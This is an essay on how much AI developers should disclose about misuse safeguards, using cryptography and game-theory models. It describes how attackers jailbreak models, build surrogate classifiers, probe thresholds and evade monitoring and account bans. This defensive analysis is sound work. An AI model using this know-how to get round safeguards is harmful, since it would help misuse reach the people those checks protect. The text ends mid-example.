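# Secrecy and disclosure of AI misuse safeguards against adaptive attackers

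## What AI misuse safeguards are and what can be hidden about them

Companies that offer large AI models to the public try to keep people from using them to build weapons, break into computer systems or commit fraud. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects such misuse. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers with separate software, monitoring past conversations, and limiting who may have an account. None of these works perfectly, and developers have to decide how much about each one to make public.

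Publishing details of safeguards lets outside researchers look for faults and honest users find out why the system refused a request. But attackers read the same details, and the ones who matter most are adaptive, meaning they change their methods in response to what they can learn about the defence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a survey of abuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes sophisticated groups that continuously test the company's safeguards.

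In June 2026, Anthropic explained why it had hidden one of its safeguards, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, sending it requests to learn how it decides, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, ship sooner and block few harmless requests. Anthropic nevertheless called its decision to hide the safeguard the wrong tradeoff. Kerckhoffs's principle, an older rule from cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. How far either argument applies to AI depends on which part of a safeguard is being considered.

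### One request, layer by layer

When someone asks a commercial chatbot how a virus infects cells, the first safeguard is access control, meaning the developer decides who may use which model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lists this practice as structured access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Individual customers can also get exemptions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a manual check of a customer's legitimacy, history of following the rules and information security.

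An input classifier then checks the question. A safety classifier is a separate system, usually a smaller AI model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Developers can run several at once, each for one kind of harm. Classifiers learn the line between allowed and blocked requests from training data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company writes rules about what is in and out of scope for its biology classifier, prepares training data from those rules, and trains the classifier on the data. The resulting boundary is statistical, and ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a policy group's introduction to the subject, stresses that such boundaries are always approximate. Usually, the classifier gives each request a score and blocks those that score above a threshold set by the developer.

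A false positive is a harmless request that the safeguard blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, and developers sometimes choose to accept that. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that developers have a classifier block so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that typing "What is protein?" set off the safeguard, though the same question later got a normal answer. The safeguard might well have blocked the virus question too.

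If a request passes, it reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about Google's Gemini models, says such training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Attackers can get past a model's safeguards, including this training, with prompting methods called jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the main danger in the case of weapons, because it expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build one.

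A safeguard can also change the model's answer instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls this "response steering". When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system adds instructions to the model's prompt that change how it responds. The answer need not reveal that these instructions were added.

An output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. Screening both inputs and outputs is now standard for the leading models, according to the Gemini paper. When either classifier flags an exchange, the developer can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model as a fallback. As of August 2026, biology questions that triggered Fable 5's classifier went to Claude Opus 5.

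Later monitoring runs after the answer has been sent, so it can use more computing power than a real-time check without keeping the user waiting. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages leave out any harmful conversations that both the method and the classifier missed. A 1% false-positive rate also means 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations, which is too many to treat alike, so each assessment includes a priority score for human review.

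Batch-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts, which can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic, for instance, summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of account-level misuse. This requires stored conversations, which some business customers do not let the developer keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a tool, in public beta since November, that helps these customers detect misuse spread across requests while the data stay in their own cloud.

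Monitoring detects and escalates misuse, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that its effectiveness depends on whether a signal reliably leads to timely action, such as human review or restricted access. The last layer is therefore action against the account, from a warning to termination. This layer is weak because accounts are replaceable, so a single ban does very little against a large operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs without permission.

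Developers call the whole arrangement defence in depth. ARI calculates that five layers, each of which stops 90% of attacks, would together let through only 0.001%, provided that the layers fail independently. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, the model refuses 90 and a monitor flags 90. If the two fail independently, about one request gets past both. If the monitor flags the same 90 that the model refuses, ten get past, as many as without the monitor. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports this kind of overlap, which is a reason to distrust estimates that assume independence.

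### Eight things a developer can keep secret

Researchers distinguish white-box access, where an attacker knows fully how a system works, from black-box access, where the attacker sees only its replies. Most real attackers are somewhere in between, because there are at least eight separate things to know about a safeguard and they know only some of them.

A developer can hide the fact that a safeguard exists. Fable 5's launch post left out one group of safeguards, which applied to requests about developing frontier AI models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* noted that the system card, the longer technical document that accompanies a model, did describe them. Users who know of such a safeguard can tell a weakened answer from the model's best effort. Outside testers and governments learn that there is a safeguard to examine, but attackers also learn that there is one to get around.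 Once a safeguard's existence is known, the developer can't make it secret again by updating the safeguard.

Disclosing **the policy a safeguard enforces** helps users most, since they can plan their work around the rules. Testers and governments need the policy to tell an error from an intended block. Attackers learn which requests they would have to disguise. Anthropic has published the categories that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers enforce. Policies change slowly. Rewriting the biology rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier took several weeks (and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%). Policies can also change only so far, because a dangerous request stays dangerous after attackers have read the rule against it.

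**The design** is the set of layers and the kind of system that does the screening. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA's account of one of its filters, which pairs a named classifier with a keyword blocklist. If a design is public, testers, governments and other developers can criticise or copy it, and attackers can work out where to focus their effort. Customers occasionally need the details too. To hinder distillation, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the context around Claude's recorded reasoning. It explained the change publicly because legitimate software also made such edits and its developers had to adjust. The design is the slowest technical part to replace, taking weeks to months by Anthropic's estimate.

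**The training data and weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who holds a classifier's weights has white-box access to it and can test any number of requests on a private copy without risking an account. The training data alone would help an attacker build a surrogate, a stand-in for the hidden system that the attacker can study offline. Disclosing either does almost nothing for honest users, but it helps outside testers and government laboratories a great deal, for the same reason that it helps attackers. A developer can retrain a leaked classifier quickly. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to make a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, though deployment could add days. But a new classifier trained on much the same data will probably resemble the old one, so a leak may stay useful to an attacker for longer than those times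 suggest.

**The threshold** is the easiest item to change because moving it requires no retraining, but every change reduces one kind of error and increases the other. An attacker who knows the threshold and can see or estimate scores learns how far a request can go without triggering the safeguard. Testers and governments need to know the threshold to interpret reported error rates. Users are affected by it but have little use for the number.

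When a developer discloses an individual safeguard decision, such as a classifier firing, the user can rephrase, complain or go elsewhere. An attacker who sees enough of these decisions can work out roughly what triggers the classifier. Testers need individual decisions to count errors, but a government could usually rely on the resulting error rates. The developer cannot take back a decision it has shown, although it can stop showing new ones. Monitoring that happens after the model has answered never has to show any.

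Account penalties deter only people who know of them. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of an attack, and sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September 2026 it has also charged for blocked requests, where the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Honest users have an interest in knowing this, since a mistaken block now costs them money, and testers and governments can check whether the penalties fall on the right people. The detail most useful to an attacker is how many flagged requests an account can make before a ban, which a developer can change quickly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new methods cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%, but that figure covers all the methods together,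 and the share due to penalties is unknown.

Disclosing **known weaknesses** helps attackers most and soonest. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity includes a score for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, which is highest for a public technique and zero for one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Testers and governments can use the same information to check a repair, and users can use it to judge how far to rely on the developer. Repair times vary widely. Anthropic estimates that adjusting a classifier takes one to ten days, and retraining a cybersecurity classifier in June 2026 took about two weeks. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless requests. In Anthropic's trial, retraining on variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, while false positives on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

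Secrecy about a weakness matters less once it has been fixed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* publicly describes flaws that government testers had found in the company's classifiers and that the company had since patched. Companies can also be late to disclose gaps in coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, which the company disclosed in August 2026.

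### Secret from whom

The developer also chooses who can see each of these items. The public version of Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report omits company secrets, preliminary analyses and information that could help attackers, and the full version stays inside the company. Anthropic also redacted passages from its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It made those passages available to its technical staff, including an internal team that stress-tests such reports, and promised to share them with some outside reviewers.

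Governments can see more than the public does. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic committed to giving designated US agencies early access to certain new models and their safeguards, and to sharing the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks so that the agencies can test them independently. ARI proposes that outside auditors verify a company's preparedness without requiring it to disclose sensitive configurations. A developer could therefore publish its policy, notify users of every block, let a government laboratory attack the classifier, and still reveal the classifier's threshold to only a few of its own engineers.

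## Kerckhoffs's principle and models of when publishing a defence helps

A threshold that only a few engineers know can still get out. Engineers change jobs, and a patient attacker may be able to work out the number from the system's replies. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should plan for attackers learning such secrets.

### The rule of 1883 and its later wordings

Auguste Kerckhoffs's article *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) gave six rules for military ciphers. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies had to protect, and the enemy could easily capture their large codebooks on a battlefield. The second rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, says that a cipher system must not depend on being kept secret, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. The third rule, which gets less attention but matters just as much for AI safeguards, says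 that users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the second rule more briefly in 1949 as "the enemy knows the system". In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended it from ciphers to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They called it open design, the principle that a system's design should not be secret. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, later told designers to assume that their opponents know the system in detail. He had heard from a former official of the US National Security Agency's computer security centre that staff there assumed serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin.

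Under these wordings, a system must stay secure even if everything except the key leaks. None of them requires a designer to publish anything, although Saltzer and Schroeder's comes close. Governments often keep secret the ciphers that protect classified information, and those ciphers may well still satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle.

The case for publication also depends on the claim that outsiders will find flaws the designers missed and that the designers will then fix them. Bellovin and Bush (2002) make this claim in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, arguing that hiding a weakness makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely, partly because attackers trade such knowledge among themselves while defenders who keep quiet leave other defenders ignorant. They still accept the custom of warning a product's maker a short time before publication.

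Security researchers sometimes call the practice that grew up around these ideas security by transparency. Practitioners learn much of it through experience and shared norms, with few written records. It has always allowed some secrets, such as keys, passwords and, for a while, flaws that the maker is still repairing. Anyone applying it to AI therefore has to decide which parts of a safeguard resemble a key and which resemble a design.

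### Why a key makes a better secret than a design

*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that Kerckhoffs's principle is about choosing carefully which secrets to rely on. Keys are a good choice for two reasons. People can easily use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. A random key also lets the defender calculate how much work an attacker faces, whereas nobody can predict how hard a hidden algorithm will be to guess.

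A 128-bit key is a string of 128 random zeros and ones, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need, on average, about five billion billion years to find the right one. With a sound cipher, a key with one wrong bit fails as completely as any other wrong key, so the attacker can't get gradually closer.

The key has to be random for this to work. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, mentions a rule in the German Enigma system against substituting a letter for its neighbour in the alphabet, which reduced the combinations that Allied codebreakers had to test. Swire also explains that changing keys is so effective because an attacker who steals one user's key learns nothing about the next user's.

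A design has none of these advantages. Many people have to know it, and replacing it means building something new. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) adds a reason specific to software. Encrypted data only have to stay unreadable, but a disguised program also has to run, and theorists have proved that some programs can't do their job without revealing their code. Reverse engineering is usually easy enough that a vendor shouldn't rely on it being hard.

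Some defenders have no key to hide, though. CITP's example is a troopship crossing an ocean. The navy can't encrypt the ship, so it has to keep the route secret, even though the route is closer to an algorithm than to a key. It isn't obvious whether a safety classifier is more like a cipher or a troopship.

### Looking for a key in a safety classifier

A cipher separates people who hold a key from people who don't. A safety classifier has to distinguish honest users from attackers by what they write, and honest users hold no secret that attackers lack. Account passwords don't help, because attackers can open accounts too.

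A cipher's designers can say how many steps the best known attack would take, but a classifier's developers can only measure how often it goes wrong on test requests. This gives them an error rate for similar requests without telling them which other harmful requests would get through. Hiding the classifier slows attackers' search for errors that the developers can't list themselves.

The weights are the most obvious candidate for a key, since a classifier with a billion weights stores far more than 128 bits and a developer that runs it on its own servers can keep them private. But an attacker only needs a harmful request that gets through, and can look for one on a surrogate model. An approximate surrogate may be enough for this, whereas a key has to be exactly right. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, went through Saltzer and Schroeder's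 principles one by one and found that keeping a model's design secret gives only limited security. Attackers can build a surrogate from the hidden model's replies, and an attack that works on the surrogate will often work on the original because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes. Much of the evidence at that time came from image classifiers, so the overlap between two safety classifiers for text could be larger or smaller.

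A classifier's threshold is a weaker candidate for a secret key. If the classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, there are about a thousand possible thresholds, equivalent to a key of about ten bits. An attacker who knows a request's score can also tell from the reply whether the threshold is above or below that score, and so can narrow the range quickly. Papernot expects attackers to adapt to a fixed confidence threshold, but grants that it makes attacks harder.

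| | Random 128-bit key | Classifier weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Chance | Training on examples | A choice between two kinds of error |
| Value of a near miss to the attacker | None | Often high | Shows which way to move |
| Time to replace | Seconds | Hours to weeks | Minutes |
| What limits replacement | Almost nothing | Similar data produce similar errors | Only a narrow range is usable |

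The most serious problem seems to be that a leaked classifier may stay useful to attackers even after the developer retrains it, because the new version will probably resemble the old one. A leaked key, by contrast, is useless for future messages once it has been replaced. A developer could deliberately add randomness, and some machine-learning defences do use a secret random key. Without such a key, the classifier's weights and threshold look more like the troopship's route, which is worth hiding during the voyage if the navy has no better secret.

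### Anderson's result: secrecy slows both sides

If hiding a classifier makes its errors slower to find, it may also slow the people trying to fix them. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) compares open software, whose source code testers and attackers can read, with closed software, which they can only test by trying inputs and observing the results. It shows that under ideal conditions the choice makes no difference to security in the long run.

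The argument starts with a program that has many bugs. A bug that turns up at rate r in random testing has probability e⁻ʳᵗ of remaining undetected after t tests. Testers tend to find the common bugs first. After ten minutes they might find one that causes a failure about every ten minutes, and after half an hour, with some luck, one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. Progress slows because the remaining bugs are increasingly rare.

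Anderson's appendix makes this exact. Let N be the number of bugs left after t tests, and E the expected number of bugs that the next test will hit. Testers remove each bug as soon as they find it, so N falls at rate E:

dN/dt = −E

The sum N + Et changes at the rate −E + E + t(dE/dt) = t(dE/dt), which is negative because E falls as bugs disappear. The sum therefore never rises above its starting value, N₀, the original number of bugs. Et can't exceed N₀ either, so E is at most N₀/t. Anderson then argues, less rigorously, that over a wide middle range of testing E stays close to K/t, where the constant K depends on the quality of the original code. Engineers had already observed the practical consequence, that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing if it is to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

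Suppose that closing the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If λ is 7, the ten-minute bug takes over an hour and the 42-minute bug almost five hours. The vendor's t hours of testing then achieve only what t/λ hours would have achieved with open code, so anyone who could read the code would encounter λ times as many failures. But attackers can't read it either, so they are also slower by a factor of λ. The two factors cancel, and attackers find bugs at the rate K/t, as they would in the open system.

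This depends on the vendor's testers working under the same restriction as the attackers. An AI developer's own staff usually don't, since they can study the classifier's weights while attackers see only its replies. In Anderson's equations, if insiders test for a hours with full access and outsiders test for b hours without it, attackers find flaws at the rate K/(λa + b), compared with K/(a + b) if everyone has full access. Secrecy now helps the defender for the same hours of testing.

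Opening a system can still make it better if openness attracts enough extra testers. With 10,000 hours of inside testing, 50,000 hours of outside testing and a λ of 10, the closed system is as good as an open one with 150,000 hours of testing, so opening it helps only if publication brings in more than 90,000 additional hours. As outside testing accumulates, though, b comes to dominate both formulas and the advantage of secrecy fades. Anderson expected this to happen fairly fast for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers would soon outwork a few dozen employees, even with a λ of 100.

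It may take longer for a safety classifier. Only tests whose results reach the developer count towards b, so an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret adds nothing to b unless monitoring detects it. The length of the head start probably depends more on how many outsiders report what they find than on how well the developer guards the weights.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson's model assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that testing is random, that testers remove bugs as fast as they find them, and that no repair introduces a new one. Some of these assumptions fit safety classifiers poorly. Retraining on one jailbreak can change how the classifier treats many other requests, so a repair can block a family of attacks or open a new gap. Attackers also don't test at random, because they want answers to particular questions.

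Anderson discusses several ways in which real software departs from the ideal, one of which is timing. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can quickly check whether it applies to an open system, while attackers on a closed system may first have to build test cases. Repairs also take time and money. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Opening the code at the start produces many bug reports, and a vendor might reasonably want to avoid paying for all those repairs at once.

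Secrecy can also weaken a vendor's motive to fix flaws. Anderson's team had seen vendors leave known flaws unfixed until publicity forced them to act. One vendor, given nine months' notice before publication, spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. The model omits such delays because it treats a bug as gone once someone finds it. A developer may find it easy to postpone repairing a secret classifier, because users and competitors can't see the fault.

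The departure that probably matters most for AI involves rare flaws. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only about a thousand hours to find one of them. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about one chance in a thousand of having already found that particular bug. Anderson concludes that large numbers of rare bugs favour attack over defence.

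In that situation λ no longer cancels out. The defender's million hours remove about 1,000 of the million bugs, which hardly changes the attacker's prospects. If secrecy makes every bug ten times harder to find, the defender removes about 100 bugs instead of 1,000, which makes little difference, but the attacker needs about 10,000 hours instead of 1,000 to find one. A classifier's errors might be similarly numerous, because people can word a harmful request in a practically unlimited number of ways. If so, hiding the classifier would be worthwhile even if it hindered the developer's own testers. But errors can also be related, so that one repair removes many of them. Anthropic's trial suggests this can happen, since retraining on variations of known jailbreaks sharply reduced the success of later attacks. In that case testing accomplishes more, so secrecy that hinders it does more harm.

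In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson rejected some readers' interpretation of the result as meaning that open systems are never better than closed ones. Most real systems depart from the theorem's assumptions in important ways, and it is useful because it directs attention to those departures.

Some evidence exists on how publication affects attacks on ordinary software, but it concerns the disclosure of individual flaws, not whole designs. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that their finders announced to everyone with flaws that they first reported to vendors. Immediate publication made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. According to an account of the research published by LSE, which describes a log of 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms, the total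 number of attacks was about the same either way, but immediate publication made them begin and end sooner. That roughly fits Anderson's symmetry. A similar total doesn't mean similar harm, though, because a week's delay can help a defender a lot, but only if the defender uses it to install a repair.

### Swire's model: how much an attack resembles the first one

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) reconciles the programmers' slogan that "there is no security through obscurity" with the military's that "loose lips sink ships". He compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publication is best when it mainly helps defenders, as open-source programmers expect, and secrecy is best when publication would mainly help attackers. When disclosure helps both a great deal, defenders need a way to share the information among themselves.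 Sometimes it helps neither, usually because everyone already knows the information.

Details of a single safeguard can fall into all four cases. Publishing the policy mainly helps defenders, while publishing the exact threshold mainly helps attackers. Details of an unrepaired weakness would help both sides, so the developer might share them with a government laboratory but not with the public. Announcing that a classifier screens both requests and answers helps neither side, because everyone already expects it.

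How much attackers gain depends on what Swire calls uniqueness, or how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Swire's 2001 draft gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but someone who gets past it or watches a companion fall will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. The pit's value therefore depends on how often people attack, what they learn, whether they share it, and whether the owner can move the pit.

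Secrecy helps less when attackers can try many times. Swire wrote that the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers in 2001, and that a trap that works ten times won't keep working against someone who can try thousands of times at almost no cost. Requests to a chatbot are also cheap, and account bans raise the cost only slightly for large groups.

Aitel (2004), a security researcher, objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that Swire had misunderstood the word "attack". Researchers usually attack a program by studying it on their own machines, where they can run it as often as they like and reset it after every failure. Only a few kinds of target, such as web applications, force them to study software that someone else hosts. Commercial safety classifiers are also hosted by someone else, so Aitel's criticism is weaker here than it was for the packaged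 software Swire had in mind, provided that the weights stay private. An attacker with a leaked copy or a good surrogate can run unlimited tests on their own machine, as Aitel described.

**What attackers learn** varies from one safeguard to another. A refusal is like the pit, since the attacker sees where it is. Monitoring after the answer is like a hidden camera, and Swire makes surveillance the main exception to the case for openness. People can pass a camera many times without learning that it exists, and its owner reveals it only by acting on the pictures. Swire compares this with British intelligence in the First World War, which decoded a German telegram to Mexico and then went to great trouble to make the leak seem to come from inside the Mexican government. A developer that bans accounts has a similar problem, because an immediate ban shows the attacker which conversation caused it.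 Delaying the ban would hide the connection but leave the account open for longer.

Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, pointed out that defenders find it hard to judge how much attackers are learning, and that guessing too low leads to bad decisions, such as assuming a secret will hold for weeks when it won't. Swire agreed that how much attackers learn is often hard to estimate. Swire's 2004 model ranks its factors only as high or low, so a developer can't use it to work out how many refusals an attacker would need to see before a hidden classifier is no longer usefully hidden.

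According to Swire, interviews with network security experts suggested that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, because some attackers profit from keeping a method to themselves and many others lack skill. An unskilled attacker following written instructions may get stuck at step 23 and not know why. Whether this holds for AI safeguards may depend on the attack. Anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt that someone has posted, but an attack that has to be adapted to each new question still takes skill. So secrecy may keep working against casual users for some time after expert attackers have got past it.

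**Rapid change** gives secrecy its best chance of working. If an owner fills in old pits and digs new ones at random every night, attackers can't use what they learned from earlier attempts. Swire suggests doing the same with software, perhaps by shipping it in many slightly different versions. An AI developer is well placed to do this because it can replace a classifier on its own servers overnight, whereas a software vendor has to tell millions of customers about a patch, which also alerts attackers. But because the new classifier resembles the old one, most of what attackers learned about the old one still applies. Changes also disrupt honest users, whose requests may stop working from one day to the next.

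Swire's model also covers the benefits of disclosure, and on these a hosted classifier looks closer to the military case. Publication helps defenders most when many independent parties run a system, when there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and when no central authority can make them all install a fix. A developer that hosts its own classifier can repair it without anyone's cooperation and can brief a government laboratory privately, so it gains less from publishing than the maintainers of a popular firewall would. Outside experts may still spot errors that its staff have missed, and other developers could learn from the design.

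The first developer leaves those other developers out of its own calculation. Swire, in a 2001 draft, calls this an externality, because the owner of a system weighs how openness affects itself and ignores the benefits to everyone else. Swire predicts that companies with monopoly power, and government agencies, will hide more than is good for society. Secrecy may therefore be worthwhile for a developer but not for users or the rest of the industry.

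### Pavlovic's objection: attackers have limits

Kerckhoffs and Shannon tell defenders to imagine an enemy who knows everything about the system. Pavlovic thinks this enemy is unrealistic. Shannon's attacker also had unlimited computing power, and modern cryptography began when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman considered attackers with limited computing power instead. But cryptographers still assumed that the attacker would find any practical attack that exists. Pavlovic calls this attacker an omnipotent programmer. Real attackers see only part of a system and may never think of the right attack.

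To measure this limit, Pavlovic defines logical complexity, which counts the steps it takes to work out an attack from a description of the system, whereas ordinary computational complexity counts the steps it takes to run the attack. Formally, logical complexity is the running time of the fastest among the shortest programs that turn the system's code into the attack's code. A system is logically secure if this time is long for every attack on it.

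An attack can be easy to run but extremely hard to discover. Pavlovic imagines a cipher that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. Most experts believed that the conjecture was true, so a proof, and with it an attack, probably existed. But in 2011 nobody had found a proof, despite a million-dollar prize.

Pavlovic's argument for secrecy is weaker than it may seem. He assumes that attackers can read the system's code, because reverse engineering is easy, but that finding an attack is still difficult. A developer could accept his claims about logical complexity and still publish its classifier's design. Only his claim that attackers have a limited ability to observe supports hiding anything, and Swire's variable for learning expresses much the same idea.

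Logical complexity also lacks a key's main advantage, which is that the defender can calculate how much protection the key gives. No general method can find the shortest program that turns one piece of code into another, so nobody can compute Pavlovic's measure for a real system. If skilled testers needed 500 hours to find a jailbreak, that figure describes only those testers and the tools they had, and someone with a new idea or a better AI assistant might find one in an afternoon.

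Pavlovic also proposes that defenders study their attackers. He observes that an attacker who gets inside has to hide every trace, while the defender needs to notice only one. This reverses the usual view, in which the defender has to guard every way in and the attacker needs only one. He illustrates the proposal with a game in which two players push against each other's borders. A defender who pushes back at every point eventually loses, but one who gives up a little ground as bait and watches how the attacker moves into it wins in the long run. AI developers can already do some of this, since every request passes through their servers and attackers can't see what the monitoring records.

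Pavlovic admits that the game is crude. It assumes that the attacker takes every bait, and it works only if the defender starts with enough territory. With spam or petty fraud, a developer may be able to accept some losses and let a suspicious account continue for a few days to learn its methods. Biological weapons are different, because the bait would be the serious help that the safeguard exists to withhold.

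## Commitment games in which the attacker sees only part of the defence

Game theorists who study the protection of airports and ports have quantified a narrower version of the question in Swire's model. In their models, a defender with too few guards chooses what to protect, and an attacker who may have watched the guards chooses where to strike. AI developers face a similar shortage because their most careful checks, such as a large classifier or a human reader, cost too much to run on every request. They have to decide where to use these checks and how much to let attackers know about it.

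### Guards, targets and who moves first

A security game has a defender, an attacker and a list of targets. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) gives each target four payoffs, one for each side if the attacker strikes while the target is guarded and one for each side if it is unguarded. The payoffs can take almost any values, as long as guarding a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. A pure strategy is one arrangement of the guards. A mixed strategy chooses among arrangements at random with set probabilities, for example by sending the only dog team to terminal 1 with 60% probability each morning and to terminal 2 otherwise.

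In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each way of placing the guards. The attacker learns these probabilities and picks the best target, but doesn't know where the guards are on a given day. Los Angeles airport used this model to place checkpoints and dog teams, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used it to assign marshals to flights.

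The usual alternative is simultaneous play, in which neither side sees the other's plan. Game theorists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. As Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, an attacker in simultaneous play has to work out the defender's plan from the defender's interests, which an attacker who can see the odds of each target being defended doesn't need to know.

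A defender can gain from being watched, and Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets one more from a than from b. In simultaneous play the leader therefore chooses a, the follower expects this and chooses c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can instead show in advance that it will play a and b equally often, the follower gets an average of ½ from either c or d. The leader can break the tie by playing b very slightly more often, so the follower chooses d and the leader gets about 2.5.

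The leader gains by promising to do something that will be against its interest when it acts, and the promise works only because the follower can see that the leader keeps it. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, committing to the best mixed strategy never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, since the leader could always commit to its Nash strategy. Airport police can build a reputation for keeping their promises because they patrol every day, while an attacker watches for weeks before acting once.

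Visible commitment gives the defender no such advantage in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Xu's example is fare dodging on a metro, where the passenger's fine is the operator's income and the unpaid fare is the operator's loss. In these games each side gets the same payoff in the Stackelberg solution as in the Nash solution, so showing the odds to an attacker who reasons well neither helps nor hurts the defender.

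### Two kinds of request and one deep check

Suppose a developer can deeply check only one of two types of request, A and B, at a time. An unchecked attack gains the attacker 4 if it is type A and 2 if it is type B. A checked attack gains nothing. The developer loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum.

Let p be the probability that the developer checks A. An attack on A then gains 4(1 − p) on average, and an attack on B gains 2p, because B goes unchecked whenever the developer is checking A. Raising p makes A less attractive and B more so. The developer does best where the two are equal:

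4(1 − p) = 2p, so p = 2/3

At that point, either attack gains 4/3 on average, and the attacker can't do better even by knowing the two-thirds figure exactly.

This protection depends on hiding the draw, which is the choice of what to check each time. An attacker who sees the draw always attacks the unchecked type, and gains 2 when the developer checks A and 4 when it checks B. With p at 2/3, the attacker's average gain is 8/3, twice as much as before. If every draw leaks, the developer's best plan is to check A every time, which limits its loss to 2.

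| Developer's plan | Attacker always tries A | Attacker knows the odds | Attacker sees each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Check A half the time | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Check A two-thirds of the time | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 |

In the top row, the developer always checks A and tells nobody. An attacker who naively goes for the bigger prize gets nothing, but one who finds out switches to B and gains 2. If q is the chance that the attacker knows, the average loss is 2q, which is below 4/3 only when q is less than 2/3. A developer that is confident of its secret could reasonably choose this policy.

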